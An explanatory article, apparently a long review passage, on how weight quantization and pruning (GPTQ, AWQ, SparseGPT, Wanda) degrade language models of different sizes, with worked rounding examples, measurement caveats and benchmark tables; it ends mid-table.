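# How the Quality Cost of Compressing Language Models Changes with Model Size

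## What compression does to a model, and how its cost is measured

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller, so that it needs less memory and runs faster. Developers mostly use two techniques to compress large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits each, and pruning removes some of the numbers. Either one usually makes the model somewhat worse. Published results disagree on whether larger models lose more or less quality than smaller ones, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the loss and which models they compare.

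A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The model is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, multiplies them by large matrices and passes the result on. The entries of those matrices are the weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The number of weights is the model's parameter count, N. The values that pass through the layers are the activations, which the model recomputes for each text.

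Developers commonly store weights in a 16-bit format, which takes two bytes per weight. At that precision GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 GB, while a single high-end B200 chip holds 192 GB (Lin, Tang and colleagues, *AWQ*, 2023). At 4 bits the same weights would need less than 90 GB. Using fewer bits also makes the model faster, because a model that writes one token at a time spends most of its time fetching weights from memory.

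### Rounding four weights

A 4-bit number can take 16 values, for example the whole numbers from −8 to 7. A 3-bit number can take eight, from −4 to 3. Real weights are small fractions, so a quantizer needs a scale factor, or step, to translate between the two. Lin and colleagues use a simple rule for a group of weights w at bit-width b:

step = max|w| / 2^(b−1)

rounded weight = step × round(w / step)

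Suppose a group contains the weights 0.12, −0.80, 0.33 and 0.46. At 4 bits the step is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10, so the computer stores the whole numbers 1, −8, 3 and 5, plus the step. At 3 bits the step doubles to 0.20. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation with the second weight changed to −6.40.

| Group | Step | Weights after rounding | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12, −0.80, 0.33, 0.46 at 4 bits | 0.10 | 0.10, −0.80, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.09 |
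| The same at 3 bits | 0.20 | 0.20, −0.80, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.12, −6.40, 0.33, 0.46 at 4 bits | 0.80 | 0, −6.40, 0, 0.80 | 0.79 |
| The same at 3 bits | 1.60 | 0, −6.40, 0, 0 | 0.91 |

One large weight does more harm here than losing a bit. It increases the step size for the whole group, so the small weights round to zero or to a value far from their own. If the three small weights were in a separate group, their 4-bit step would be about 0.06 instead of 0.80.

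That is the reason for small groups, but they take more storage because each group needs its own scale factor. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, measured this trade-off with 3-bit weights on two public models of about 175 billion parameters, OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B. Groups of 1,024 weights added about 0.02 bits per weight and lowered perplexity, an error measure explained below, by about 0.2 on average. Groups of 128 added about 0.15 bits and lowered perplexity by a further 0.1. Group size matters less when each weight has more bits. Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer's *The case for 4-bit precision* (2022) found that smaller groups helped most models at 4 bits but made no difference at 6. Describing a model as "4-bit" therefore doesn't fully specify how coarse the rounding was, because that also depends on group size.

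Activations can be rounded the same way. The usual shorthand is W4 for 4-bit weights and W4A4 for 4-bit weights and activations. Activations are often harder to round accurately than weights because some are activation outliers, values far larger in magnitude than their neighbours, which have the same effect as the −6.40 above.

The table shows round-to-nearest, the simplest method, which rounds each weight independently. GPTQ rounds the weights one at a time. After rounding each weight, it adjusts the remaining unrounded ones so that the layer's output on some sample text changes as little as possible. For example, if a weight is rounded up from 0.46 to 0.50, GPTQ can slightly lower a later weight that receives similar inputs to offset the increase.

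AWQ is based on the observation that the few weights that multiply large activations matter much more than the rest. It enlarges these weights before rounding and shrinks the matching activations by the same factor, which leaves their product unchanged but reduces the rounding error. In the first group above, doubling 0.33 gives 0.66, which rounds to 0.70. Halving that gives 0.35, an error of 0.02, compared with 0.03 from plain rounding. When Lin and colleagues tested this on the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model at 3 bits, doubling the most important 1% of channels (a channel is the set of weights that share one input) cut perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. The uncompressed model's perplexity was 10.86. Multiplying by four did slightly worse than doubling because the enlarged weights had begun to increase the rounding step for the other weights in their groups.

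### Removing weights

*ROSE* (2026) divides pruning into two kinds. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero wherever they lie, while structured pruning removes whole units such as channels, layers or attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens). Sparsity is the share of weights removed. At 50% sparsity, pruning by size alone would remove 0.12 and 0.33 from the first example group. Wanda, a widely used method, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input activation and removes the weights with the smallest products. If the activations for 0.12 were ten times larger than those for the other weights, Wanda would keep it and remove 0.33 and 0.46. Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh's *SparseGPT* (2023) also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones, much as GPTQ does. It reached 50 to 60% sparsity on OPT-175B and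 BLOOM-176B with little loss of accuracy and no retraining.

Scattered zeros leave the matrices as large as before, so ordinary chips gain little speed from them. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that puts two zeros in every block of four weights, which some hardware can exploit. Structured pruning produces smaller matrices that run faster on any hardware, but it lowers quality more, so developers usually train the pruned model for a while to recover some of the loss. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, call this sequence of pruning and recovery the standard recipe. A structurally pruned model's score therefore often reflects the later training as well as the pruning, and is not directly comparable to a score from one-shot pruning.

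### Calibration, and compressing during training

GPTQ, AWQ, SparseGPT and Wanda all use typical activations, which they collect by running the model on a small sample of text called the calibration data. Plain rounding of weights doesn't require this sample. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from a web crawl, or roughly 262,000 tokens.

The choice of calibration sample can matter a great deal. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama 3.1 8B, a public model from Meta, to 60% sparsity with SparseGPT and changed only the calibration text. With the usual web text, the model kept 0.4% of its original score on programming tests. With an even mix of general, commonsense, programming and mathematical text, it kept 52.3%. Average accuracy on two commonsense tests varied by only 2.85 points across the four calibration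 choices they compared. Two studies of the same model, method and sparsity could therefore report very different losses in programming performance because of their calibration text, not model size.

The methods described so far compress a finished model. When the method is quantization, this is called post-training quantization, and it takes little computation. Frantar and colleagues needed about four hours on one chip for a 175-billion-parameter model. The alternative, quantization-aware training, simulates the rounding during training. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method keeps a full-precision master copy of each weight but uses the rounded copy to make predictions. Small corrections accumulate in the master copy. With a step of 0.10, a weight of 0.34 acts as 0.30 until training has raised it past 0.35, when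 it starts to act as 0.40. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would block the learning signal, so the correction step usually treats the weights as if they had not been rounded.

This way, the weights adapt to the coarse grid, and the method can often recover accuracy that post-training quantization loses. It also takes far more computation. According to *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024), developers typically try post-training quantization first and turn to training only when the damage is too great. The Chinese company Moonshot used quantization-aware training for Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. According to the model's launch page, Moonshot trained the expert parts with 4-bit weights because quantization often badly degrades models that reason at length. All the benchmark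 scores on the page are 4-bit scores, with no 16-bit scores for comparison, so readers can't work out from them how much quality was lost to compression.

### Measures of cost

The most direct measure is loss. For each token of a test text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one quarter gives 1.39. The model's loss is the average over the text, and the loss increase is the compressed model's average minus the original's.

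Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Papers often report the rise in perplexity in points, which makes it awkward to compare models of different sizes, because larger models start at a lower perplexity, where a one-point rise is a larger increase in loss.

Benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, give two further measures. The accuracy drop is the original score minus the compressed score, in percentage points. Retention is the share of the above-chance score that survives:

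retention = 100 × (compressed score − chance) / (original score − chance)

*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with chance set at 25% for questions with four options, 50% for two, and about zero for open answers. A model that falls from 60% to 25% on four-option questions does no better than guessing, so its retention is zero, whereas the simple ratio of the two scores would be 42%. Xu and colleagues use the simple ratio, so their percentages on multiple-choice tests cannot be compared with those of Zhou and colleagues. Retention is unreliable when a small model's original score is close to chance. If the original scores 28% on four-option questions, only three points lie above chance, and a one-point change in score moves retention by 33 points.

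Here are invented scores for two models after the same compression, on four-option questions and a test text.

| | Smaller model | Larger model | Less harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before and after | 40% → 34% | 80% → 70% | |
| Accuracy drop | 6 points | 10 points | smaller |
| Retention | 60% | 82% | larger |
| Perplexity, before and after | 20 → 22 | 8 → 9 | |
| Perplexity rise | 2 points | 1 point | larger |
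| Loss increase | 0.095 nats | 0.118 nats | smaller |

The figures in the table are accurate and typical, but a paper could cite them as evidence either that larger models lose more quality under compression or that they lose less.

All of these measures are averages, so gains can cancel losses. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The changes in each direction roughly balance because models tend to choose their wrong answers by a narrow margin, so a small disturbance can change them. On one broad knowledge test, 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones.

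Dutta and colleagues recommend also measuring the distance from the original model, either by counting flips or by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL divergence can be misleading in comparisons between different models, which any study of model size requires. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models and counted how often the most likely next token changed. In comparisons across different models and texts, KL divergence was lower for the copy with more changed tokens in 11% of cases. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, was lower for that copy in 1% of cases, but few reports include it.

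Perplexity in particular can remain good when a model is no longer useful. Salim and colleagues removed 30% of the structure of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 0.74 to 0.41. Plain language modelling was the last ability to decline. Song and colleagues report that 4-bit quantization can also cause large losses in mathematical reasoning with only small changes in perplexity. Loss increase is therefore a poor guide to whether a compressed model is still useful, but it is still the best measure for finding smooth trends across model sizes because it does not depend on chance levels or question difficulty.

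### What stays fixed as N grows

Suppose a 10-billion-parameter model loses less quality at 4 bits than a 1-billion-parameter model, with the same compression method and the same measure. The result can still differ depending on whether the models are compared at equal training tokens, equal tokens per parameter, equal internal damage or equal memory.

If both models were trained on 1 trillion tokens, the smaller one had 1,000 tokens per parameter and the larger one 100, so they differ in how heavily they were trained as well as in size. Matching this ratio (D/N) would require training the larger model on 10 trillion tokens. Kumar and colleagues, working with models of 30 to 220 million parameters, found that larger models lose less quality when trained on the same number of tokens. They also found that the quality loss roughly follows D/N, which would remove most of the larger models' advantage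 when the ratio is the same. D/N varies widely among public models. A common rule of thumb for the best use of training compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B had about 2,000.

Comparing models at equal internal damage shows how the rest of the network responds to an error, separately from how much error compression causes. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, disabled parts of models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters until each had lost the same amount of internal support for the right answer. The larger models passed more of that loss on to their output. Larger models could still lose less quality at 4 bits if rounding does less damage inside them to begin with.

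Someone with a fixed amount of hardware needs to compare models that take up the same amount of memory, which is the number of parameters times the bits per weight. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and a 16-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which both take 8 GB. Even if the larger model loses more to compression than the smaller one would at the same bit-width, it may still be the better choice because it scored higher before compression.

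## Quantizing public models of different sizes

The cheapest way to study the effect of size is to quantize every size in a family of public models the same way and run the same tests before and after. A family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name, usually with a similar design. At 4 bits and below, most of these comparisons find that larger models keep more of their quality. The clearest exceptions involve rounded activations and very long inputs.

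### Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Zhou and colleagues tested 76 combinations of model, method and bit-width on 11 benchmarks, rounding only the weights. They ran GPTQ on all ten of their models at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, and three other methods on six of the models at 4 and 3 bits. They tested most model families at only one or two sizes but tested Alibaba's Qwen3 at five, so the size comparison uses those five models, one method and nine of the benchmarks. The table gives retention, with B for billions of parameters.

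| Bit-width and task type | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, all tasks | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 bits, all tasks | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 bits, all tasks | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 3 bits, commonsense | 55.3% | 70.2% | 85.2% | 89.5% | 93.7% |
| 3 bits, knowledge | 15.5% | 39.0% | 66.3% | 77.4% | 83.6% |
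| 3 bits, reasoning | 20.9% | 23.5% | 65.7% | 76.5% | 86.4% |
| 2 bits, all tasks | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

Rounding to 8 bits caused no measurable loss at any size. At 4 bits, the 0.6B model lost 29% of its above-chance score and the 14B model lost 2%. Nearly all of that improvement came between 0.6B and 4B, where the share retained rose by about 25 points, compared with less than 3 points between 4B and 14B. At 3 bits, the share retained still rose by more than 15 points from 4B to 14B. At 2 bits, all five models scored close to chance, and the small differences between them don't follow size.

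The measured effect of model size depends on the type of test. In commonsense tests, a model might choose the ending that best fits a short description of an everyday scene. The knowledge tests cover trivia and academic subjects, and the reasoning tests include school mathematics. At 3 bits, the difference in retention between the smallest and largest models was 38 points on the commonsense tests, but more than 65 points on knowledge and reasoning. Retention on reasoning barely changed between 0.6B and 1.7B, then rose by 42 points at 4B.

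Small differences between neighbouring sizes mean little here. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of methods, the figures for the 8B and 14B models differ from those above, even for knowledge and reasoning, where the benchmarks are the same. The 14B model's knowledge retention at 3 bits is 83.6% in one place and 87.6% in the other. The half-point gap between 4B and 8B at 4 bits is much smaller than this four-point discrepancy, but the gap between 1.7B and 4B is much larger. Retention is also less reliable for the smallest models, because their original scores may be close to chance.

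The trend doesn't seem to be limited to GPTQ. In both families where Zhou and colleagues tested two sizes with all four methods, the larger model kept more of its quality at 3 bits with every method. They also found that rounding errors grew less from layer to layer in the larger Qwen3 models, which is consistent with the trend.

Results for Llama 3.1 Instruct from Dadgarnia and colleagues (2026) cover a wider range of sizes. 3-bit GPTQ quantization lowered the 8B model's average accuracy on five benchmarks by 14.5 points, from 73.71% to 59.18%, and the 70B model's by about 2 points, from 78.99% to 77.01%.

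Size may not explain all of that gap, because public models of different sizes usually also differ in tokens per parameter. A 70B model trained on the same text as Llama 3 8B would have about 230 tokens per parameter instead of about 2,000. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, quality loss rose roughly in line with that ratio, so some of the 8B model's loss may come from its training. Developers normally publish one finished model per size, so comparing models within a family can't separate the two causes.

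Meta trained Llama 3 on several times as much text as Llama 2, which may be why it lost more quality under some quantization methods. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B retained 81.6% of its score under 3-bit GPTQ, while Llama 3 8B retained only 67.5%, although it is slightly larger. With plain rounding, they retained 60.0% and 39.3%. With the other two methods, the models were within a point of each other. The two generations also differ in more than training text, so this comparison can't show how much of the damage comes from heavier training.

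### Llama, from 1 to 405 billion parameters

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, covered the widest range of sizes. They applied four quantization methods to 12 instruction-tuned models, from 1B to 405B parameters, and ran 13 benchmarks, 12 of which come from two public leaderboards of six each. The older leaderboard has easier questions, many of them multiple-choice. The newer one has harder questions and subtracts the score expected from guessing, so the share of its average score that remains after quantization is close to retention. The table shows their results with 4-bit AWQ on the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models.

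| Model | Easier tests, before and after | Harder tests, before and after | Share kept on harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.8 → 42.1 | 11.6 → 8.8 | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 → 59.8 | 20.4 → 19.2 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2 → 67.4 | 23.0 → 20.9 | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 → 78.7 | 40.6 → 40.4 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.9 → 82.2 | 47.7 → 42.7 | 89% |

The 1B model lost much more of its score than the larger models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 33.4% to 18.0% with AWQ and to 8.0% with GPTQ, while the 70B model's score rose slightly with both. Above 3B, the losses follow model size less regularly. With 4-bit GPTQ, the share of its original score that each model kept on the harder tests rose more steadily with size, from 56% for the smallest model to 89%, 91%, 95% and then 96% for the largest. However, Lee and colleagues used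 one GPTQ program for the two smallest models and another for the rest.

A single test accounts for the apparent reversal at the largest size, 405B, in the table. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its answer, the AWQ copy's score fell from 76.2 to 47.5. Its average on the other five tests hardly changed. The GPTQ copy of the same model scored 72.9 on IFEval, so 4-bit weights don't by themselves cause such a large drop at 405B. A fault in the AWQ copy or in the test run is a likelier cause.

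The baseline score for the 405B model is also doubtful. Lee and colleagues write that they did not measure the original model because running times exceeded 30 days, yet their tables list 16-bit scores for it. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, three different quantized copies beat the listed original by 1.7 to 1.9 points. Three quantization methods are unlikely to improve a model by nearly the same amount, so the original's score probably came from a different test set-up. If so, the small gains and losses at 405B can't be trusted.

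Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?*, addressed this problem by spreading the 405B model over several machines to measure the unquantized original under the same conditions. They ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 Instruct at 8B, 70B and 405B. They also tuned the quantization more carefully. For the 4-bit versions, they used GPTQ with groups of 128 weights, better calibration text than the usual web sample, and clipping, which keeps extreme weights from widening the gaps between rounding levels.

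| Share of original score kept | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, easier tests | 98.7% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 4-bit weights, harder tests | 96.1% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| 8-bit integer weights and activations, harder tests | 101.5% | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| 8-bit floating-point weights and activations, harder tests | 101.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

With 4-bit weights, the larger models again kept more of their original scores, but the difference between 8B and 405B on the harder tests is under three points. Lee and colleagues' GPTQ version of the same 8B model kept 91% on the harder leaderboard, five points less than Kurtić and colleagues' tuned version. The two studies also used different prompts and software, so tuning may not explain all of that gap. Still, the choice of quantization recipe can evidently matter as much as a fifty-fold increase in parameters.

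Two of the 8B figures exceed 100%, partly because the original model scored so low on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored only 3.7 points above guessing, while the 8-bit floating-point copy scored 5.7 points above, so a gain of two points counts as 156% recovery. Without GPQA, the 4-bit trend is slightly clearer, with average recovery rising from about 96% for the smallest model to 98% for the middle one and 100% for the largest.

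In the 8-bit integer row, by contrast, the larger models lost more. Both lost about 2%, while the 8B model lost nothing, even with GPQA excluded. This format also rounds activations, including outliers, to evenly spaced values. The floating-point format, whose values are closer together near zero, shows almost no loss at any size. Kurtić and colleagues saw a noticeable drop at 70B with their standard integer recipe and reduced it by adding SmoothQuant, which shifts part of the difficulty from the activations to the weights before rounding.

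Larger models' written answers also changed less after quantization. On 500 demanding chat prompts, Kurtić and colleagues measured how far the words in each quantized model's answers overlapped with those in the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 4-bit weights, the overlap was 0.58 at 8B, 0.67 at 70B and 0.70 at 405B. Unlike with average accuracy, gains can't offset losses in this measure. It may exaggerate the damage, though, because one changed word early in an answer can change the wording of the rest.

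Kurtić and colleagues found much the same on models built to reason at length before answering. These were smaller Qwen and Llama models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. The tests used competition mathematics and GPQA questions, with 20 answers sampled per question because single runs varied so much. With 4-bit weights, the Qwen models kept 93.5% of their average score at 1.5B, 98.3% at 7B, 99.0% at 14B and 99.5% at 32B. The Llama models kept 97.2% at 8B and 98.3% at 70B. The 1.5B model's largest loss was on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, where it fell from 30.1% to 24.6%. Both scores have a margin of about five points, so the drop could be partly chance, but the model scored lower on all three tests.

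### Long documents

Most of these tests use short questions. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, gave quantized models inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, enough for a whole novel. They tested Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 at 7B, 32B and 72B in two 8-bit formats and three 4-bit formats (AWQ, GPTQ and nf4, the default 4-bit format in popular software libraries). The main task was to find facts inserted in a long text, with one version in English and another covering 26 languages.

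Averaged over all models and tasks, both 8-bit formats lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. AWQ lowered it by 1.8 points, GPTQ by 2.7 and nf4 by 6.9. The losses grew with input length. At 8,000 tokens every format did about as well as the original on the English task, but at 64,000 and 128,000 the 4-bit formats fell behind.

On English retrieval at those two longer lengths, larger models mostly lost less. With nf4, Llama 8B lost 30.7 points, Qwen 7B lost 29.7 and Qwen 32B lost 15.7, while the two models of 70B and above lost less than any of these. Results with 4-bit GPTQ were more mixed. Llama 8B lost 21.2 points, but Qwen 72B also lost 10.3.

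The most striking exception to the usual pattern came in the test in 26 languages, where nf4 lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 59 points but raised that of Qwen2.5 72B, a model of almost the same size, by 0.6. Mekala and colleagues report that Llama 70B lost an average of 32 points across all tasks, while Llama 8B gained 0.6. Anyone who had tried nf4 on the 8B model and looked only at the average would have expected no trouble at 70B. That average also hid the 8B model's 30.7-point loss in English retrieval.

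Size alone can't explain the collapse, because it occurred in one model of about 70 billion parameters but not in another. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in the part of the model that encodes word positions may build up over long inputs, but they did not test this as an explanation for Llama 70B. The damage to that model also appeared with short inputs. When asked to write short biographies from a brief prompt, the original gave no checkable facts in 29% of its answers, and the nf4 copy gave none in 52%. The researchers mostly used ready-made quantized models and default settings, so more careful quantization might have avoided the collapse.

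With the default 8-bit GPTQ recipe, which rounds only the weights, Llama 70B lost noticeable accuracy until Mekala and colleagues added SmoothQuant. Lee and colleagues found that their 8-bit GPTQ version of the same model scored 1.9 points below their 4-bit version on the harder leaderboard. They read this as a reverse trend in larger models, but a poor recipe explains it at least as well.

The long-document results also show that averaging in easier tests can hide much of the damage from compression. Kurtić and colleagues and Mekala and colleagues tested the same 4-bit GPTQ files of Llama 3.1, both using tasks from the English benchmark RULER. Kurtić and colleagues averaged over many kinds of question and lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the 8B model's score fell only from 82.8 to 81.1. Mekala and colleagues kept three retrieval tasks and the two longest settings, and the same compressed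 model's score fell by 21.2 points. The two groups' results were closer at 70B, so the broad average understated the larger model's advantage as well as the total damage.

The effect of size was more regular on writing tasks, where larger models in each family lost less quality. Mekala and colleagues had models write short stories under a list of constraints, and another model scored the stories for coherence. Averaged over quantization formats, scores fell 6.8% for Qwen 7B and 2% for Qwen 32B, but rose 0.7% for Qwen 72B. Llama 70B's score fell 4.5%, while Llama 8B's fell about 10%, excluding one 8-bit format that had little effect on it.

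### Problems with several steps

Errors could also add up when a model works through a problem in stages, because a mistake in one step carries into the next. *The Quantization Trap* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in mathematics problems, using models from 0.6B to 72B and mainly the nf4 format. It sorted the GSM8K problems by the number of arithmetic steps in the correct solution. On problems with one or two steps, quantization lowered the 7B model Mistral's accuracy from 57.4% to 53.4%, a relative loss of 6.9%. On those with three or four steps, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.0%, a relative loss of 11.6%. Even the original model rarely solved longer problems, so the comparison wasn't informative for them.

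Han and colleagues' own results at 72B show little sign of this compounding, although they argue that it persists at any size and that large models merely hide it. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 72B scored 91.89% at 16 bits and 91.66% at 4 bits, or about three fewer correct answers out of 1,319. On MathQA, a set of algebra and word problems, the 4-bit version scored half a point higher than the original. A loss might still appear on problems with much longer solutions, but the evidence for compounding comes from a 7B model on problems of up to four steps.

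Even the reassuring result at 72B needs caution. The same 4-bit model scored 91.66% on one set of chips and 78.47% on another, on the same benchmark. That 13-point gap is far larger than the quarter-point difference between 16 and 4 bits. Batch size also differed between the two set-ups, and on MathQA the 16-bit and 4-bit versions ran on different numbers of chips. Another reason for caution is that the uncompressed 32B model scored lower than the uncompressed 14B model on both benchmarks, which compression can't explain. The 72B comparison on GSM8K, with matching hardware and batch size, is the most useful of the set, and it suggests that 4-bit weights do little harm to a large model on problems of this length.

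### Larger models at the same memory

A fixed amount of memory can hold either a large model at 4 bits per weight or one about a quarter of its size at 16 bits per weight. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer made this comparison in 2022 and argued that 4 bits per weight was usually the best choice for a given amount of memory.

Four bits was also generally the best choice for more recent models. Ayadi and colleagues tested Llama models of 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B with six quantization methods at 2 to 8 bits, and plotted question-answering accuracy and perplexity against the total number of bits in the weights. For a given total, larger models at 4 bits did better than smaller models at 16 bits on every dataset. Still larger models at 3 or 2 bits generally did worse than those at 4. Four bits also came out best in tests on OPT models up to 30B and Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B, although some of the larger Qwen3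 models did well at 3.

Ayadi and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between capacity and faithfulness to the original model. A 4-bit model has twice as many parameters as an 8-bit model of the same total size, and its predictions stay close enough to the original's that the extra parameters outweigh the loss in faithfulness. At 3 bits, a 1B model's predictions move much further from the original's, though an 8B model's move less. At 2 bits, the change is usually too large for extra parameters to compensate for.

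In Lee and colleagues' results, a larger model at 4 bits sometimes scored much higher than a smaller one at 16 bits while using less memory. Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits needs 1.5 GB for its weights and averaged 59.8 on the easier tests with AWQ, while the 1B model at 16 bits needs 2 GB and averaged 47.8. Llama 2 13B at 4 bits also beat the 7B model at 16 bits, 57.8 to 53.1, in less than half the memory. On the harder tests, however, Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits scored only half a point more than the 3B model at 16 bits, 20.9 to 20.4, using 4 GB compared with 6 GB.

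In some of these pairs, the larger quantized model follows instructions less well than the smaller 16-bit model. On IFEval, the 4-bit Llama 2 13B scored about two points below the 16-bit 7B model. The 405B model under 4-bit GPTQ scored 72.9, against 75.5 for the 16-bit 70B model, even though the larger model was ahead on the harder leaderboard as a whole. Someone who needs a model to follow precise formatting rules might prefer the smaller one.

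The most accurate models can also differ in size from the most reliable ones. Ayadi and colleagues checked whether models were more uncertain on questions they got wrong than on those they got right, a property that helps users decide when to trust an answer. Moderately sized models at 4 bits did best on this measure, and the 70B models did worse. The 16-bit 70B model had the same weakness, so quantization was not the main cause.

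## Pruning models of different sizes

The idea that larger models are easier to prune comes from *SparseGPT*, which tested it in 2023 on OPT, a family of public models from Meta. Removing half the weights made the small OPT models much worse but did not harm the largest ones. In newer model families, pruning still lowers benchmark scores less in larger models, but it sometimes raises their next-token loss more.

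### How SparseGPT removes weights

SparseGPT prunes one weight matrix at a time and tries to keep that layer's output on the calibration text close to the original. Each row of the matrix produces one output, and each column multiplies one input. The method first records how large the inputs typically are and how closely each pair of them moves together. It then works through the columns from left to right, in blocks of 128:

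1. For every weight in the block, it estimates the error that would remain after removing that weight and adjusting others to compensate.
2. It marks the weights with the smallest errors until it reaches the target sparsity.
3. It goes through the block column by column, sets the marked weights to zero and adjusts the weights further right in the same row.

Suppose an output depends on two inputs with weights 0.3 and 0.5. Each input has an average square of 1, and their average product is 0.8, so they carry much the same information. Removing the 0.3 without any adjustment causes an average squared error of 0.09. SparseGPT would also raise the 0.5 to 0.74, which cuts the error to 0.032. In symbols, if H is the matrix of average products between inputs:

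error from removing weight m = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

change to the other weights = −(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) × column m of H⁻¹

Wanda ignores the links between inputs and adjusts nothing, so it would judge the same weight by the full 0.09.

An exact solution would need a separate matrix inverse for every row, because pruning removes different weights from each row. SparseGPT adjusts only the weights to the right of the current column, so all rows can share one sequence of inverses. This made it possible to prune a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on one chip.

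### The OPT results

The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, before and after SparseGPT removed half the weights. The last column assumes 300 billion training tokens for every size, the figure that Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, give for the family. (They also give 180 billion in another passage.)

| OPT model | Perplexity, before and after | Loss increase (nats) | Tokens per parameter |
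|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.66 → 36.85 | 0.29 | 2,400 |
| 350M | 22.00 → 31.58 | 0.36 | 860 |
| 1.3B | 14.62 → 17.46 | 0.18 | 230 |
| 2.7B | 12.47 → 13.48 | 0.08 | 110 |
| 6.7B | 10.86 → 11.55 | 0.06 | 45 |
| 13B | 10.13 → 11.17 | 0.10 | 23 |
| 30B | 9.56 → 9.79 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 66B | 9.34 → 9.32 | 0.00 | 4.5 |
| 175B | 8.35 → 8.21 | −0.02 | 1.7 |

The trend for larger models to lose less quality when pruned is strong, with small reversals at 350M and 13B parameters. It also holds for the stricter 2:4 pattern, where the loss increase fell from 0.32 nats at 2.7B to 0.05 at 175B. The trend depends on the pruning method, however. When *SparseGPT* removed the smallest weights without using activations, perplexity rose to 193 in the smallest model and to about 43,000 in the largest.

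The paper suggests that large models have more parameters than they need, but light training could also explain the OPT results. Meta trained every OPT model on the same amount of text, so the largest had fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,000 for Llama 3 8B (last column of the table). A model trained on so little text for its size may have many weights that contribute little to its output. The OPT results can't separate this effect from that of size.

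### The same test on newer models

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the pruning method Wanda and tested it on the first two generations of Llama. At 50% sparsity, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell by 5.8 points for the first-generation 7B model, 3.3 for 13B, 1.8 for 30B and 0.3 for 65B. In Llama 2, the drop shrank from 3.5 points at 7B to less than 0.1 at 70B. The increase in loss, however, was about the same for the smallest and largest models in each generation. It was 0.25 nats at both 7B and 65B in the first, though only 0.09 at 30B, and 0.23 at 7B and 0.24 at 70B in the second.

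In *The Sparsity Whisperer*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used SparseGPT to prune Llama models of up to 405B parameters, calibrating on text from WikiText-2 instead of the usual web crawl. They averaged accuracy over six benchmarks, which they did not run on the 405B model because of the compute required.

| Model at 50% sparsity | Perplexity, before and after | Loss increase (nats) | Average accuracy, before and after |
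|---|---|---|---|
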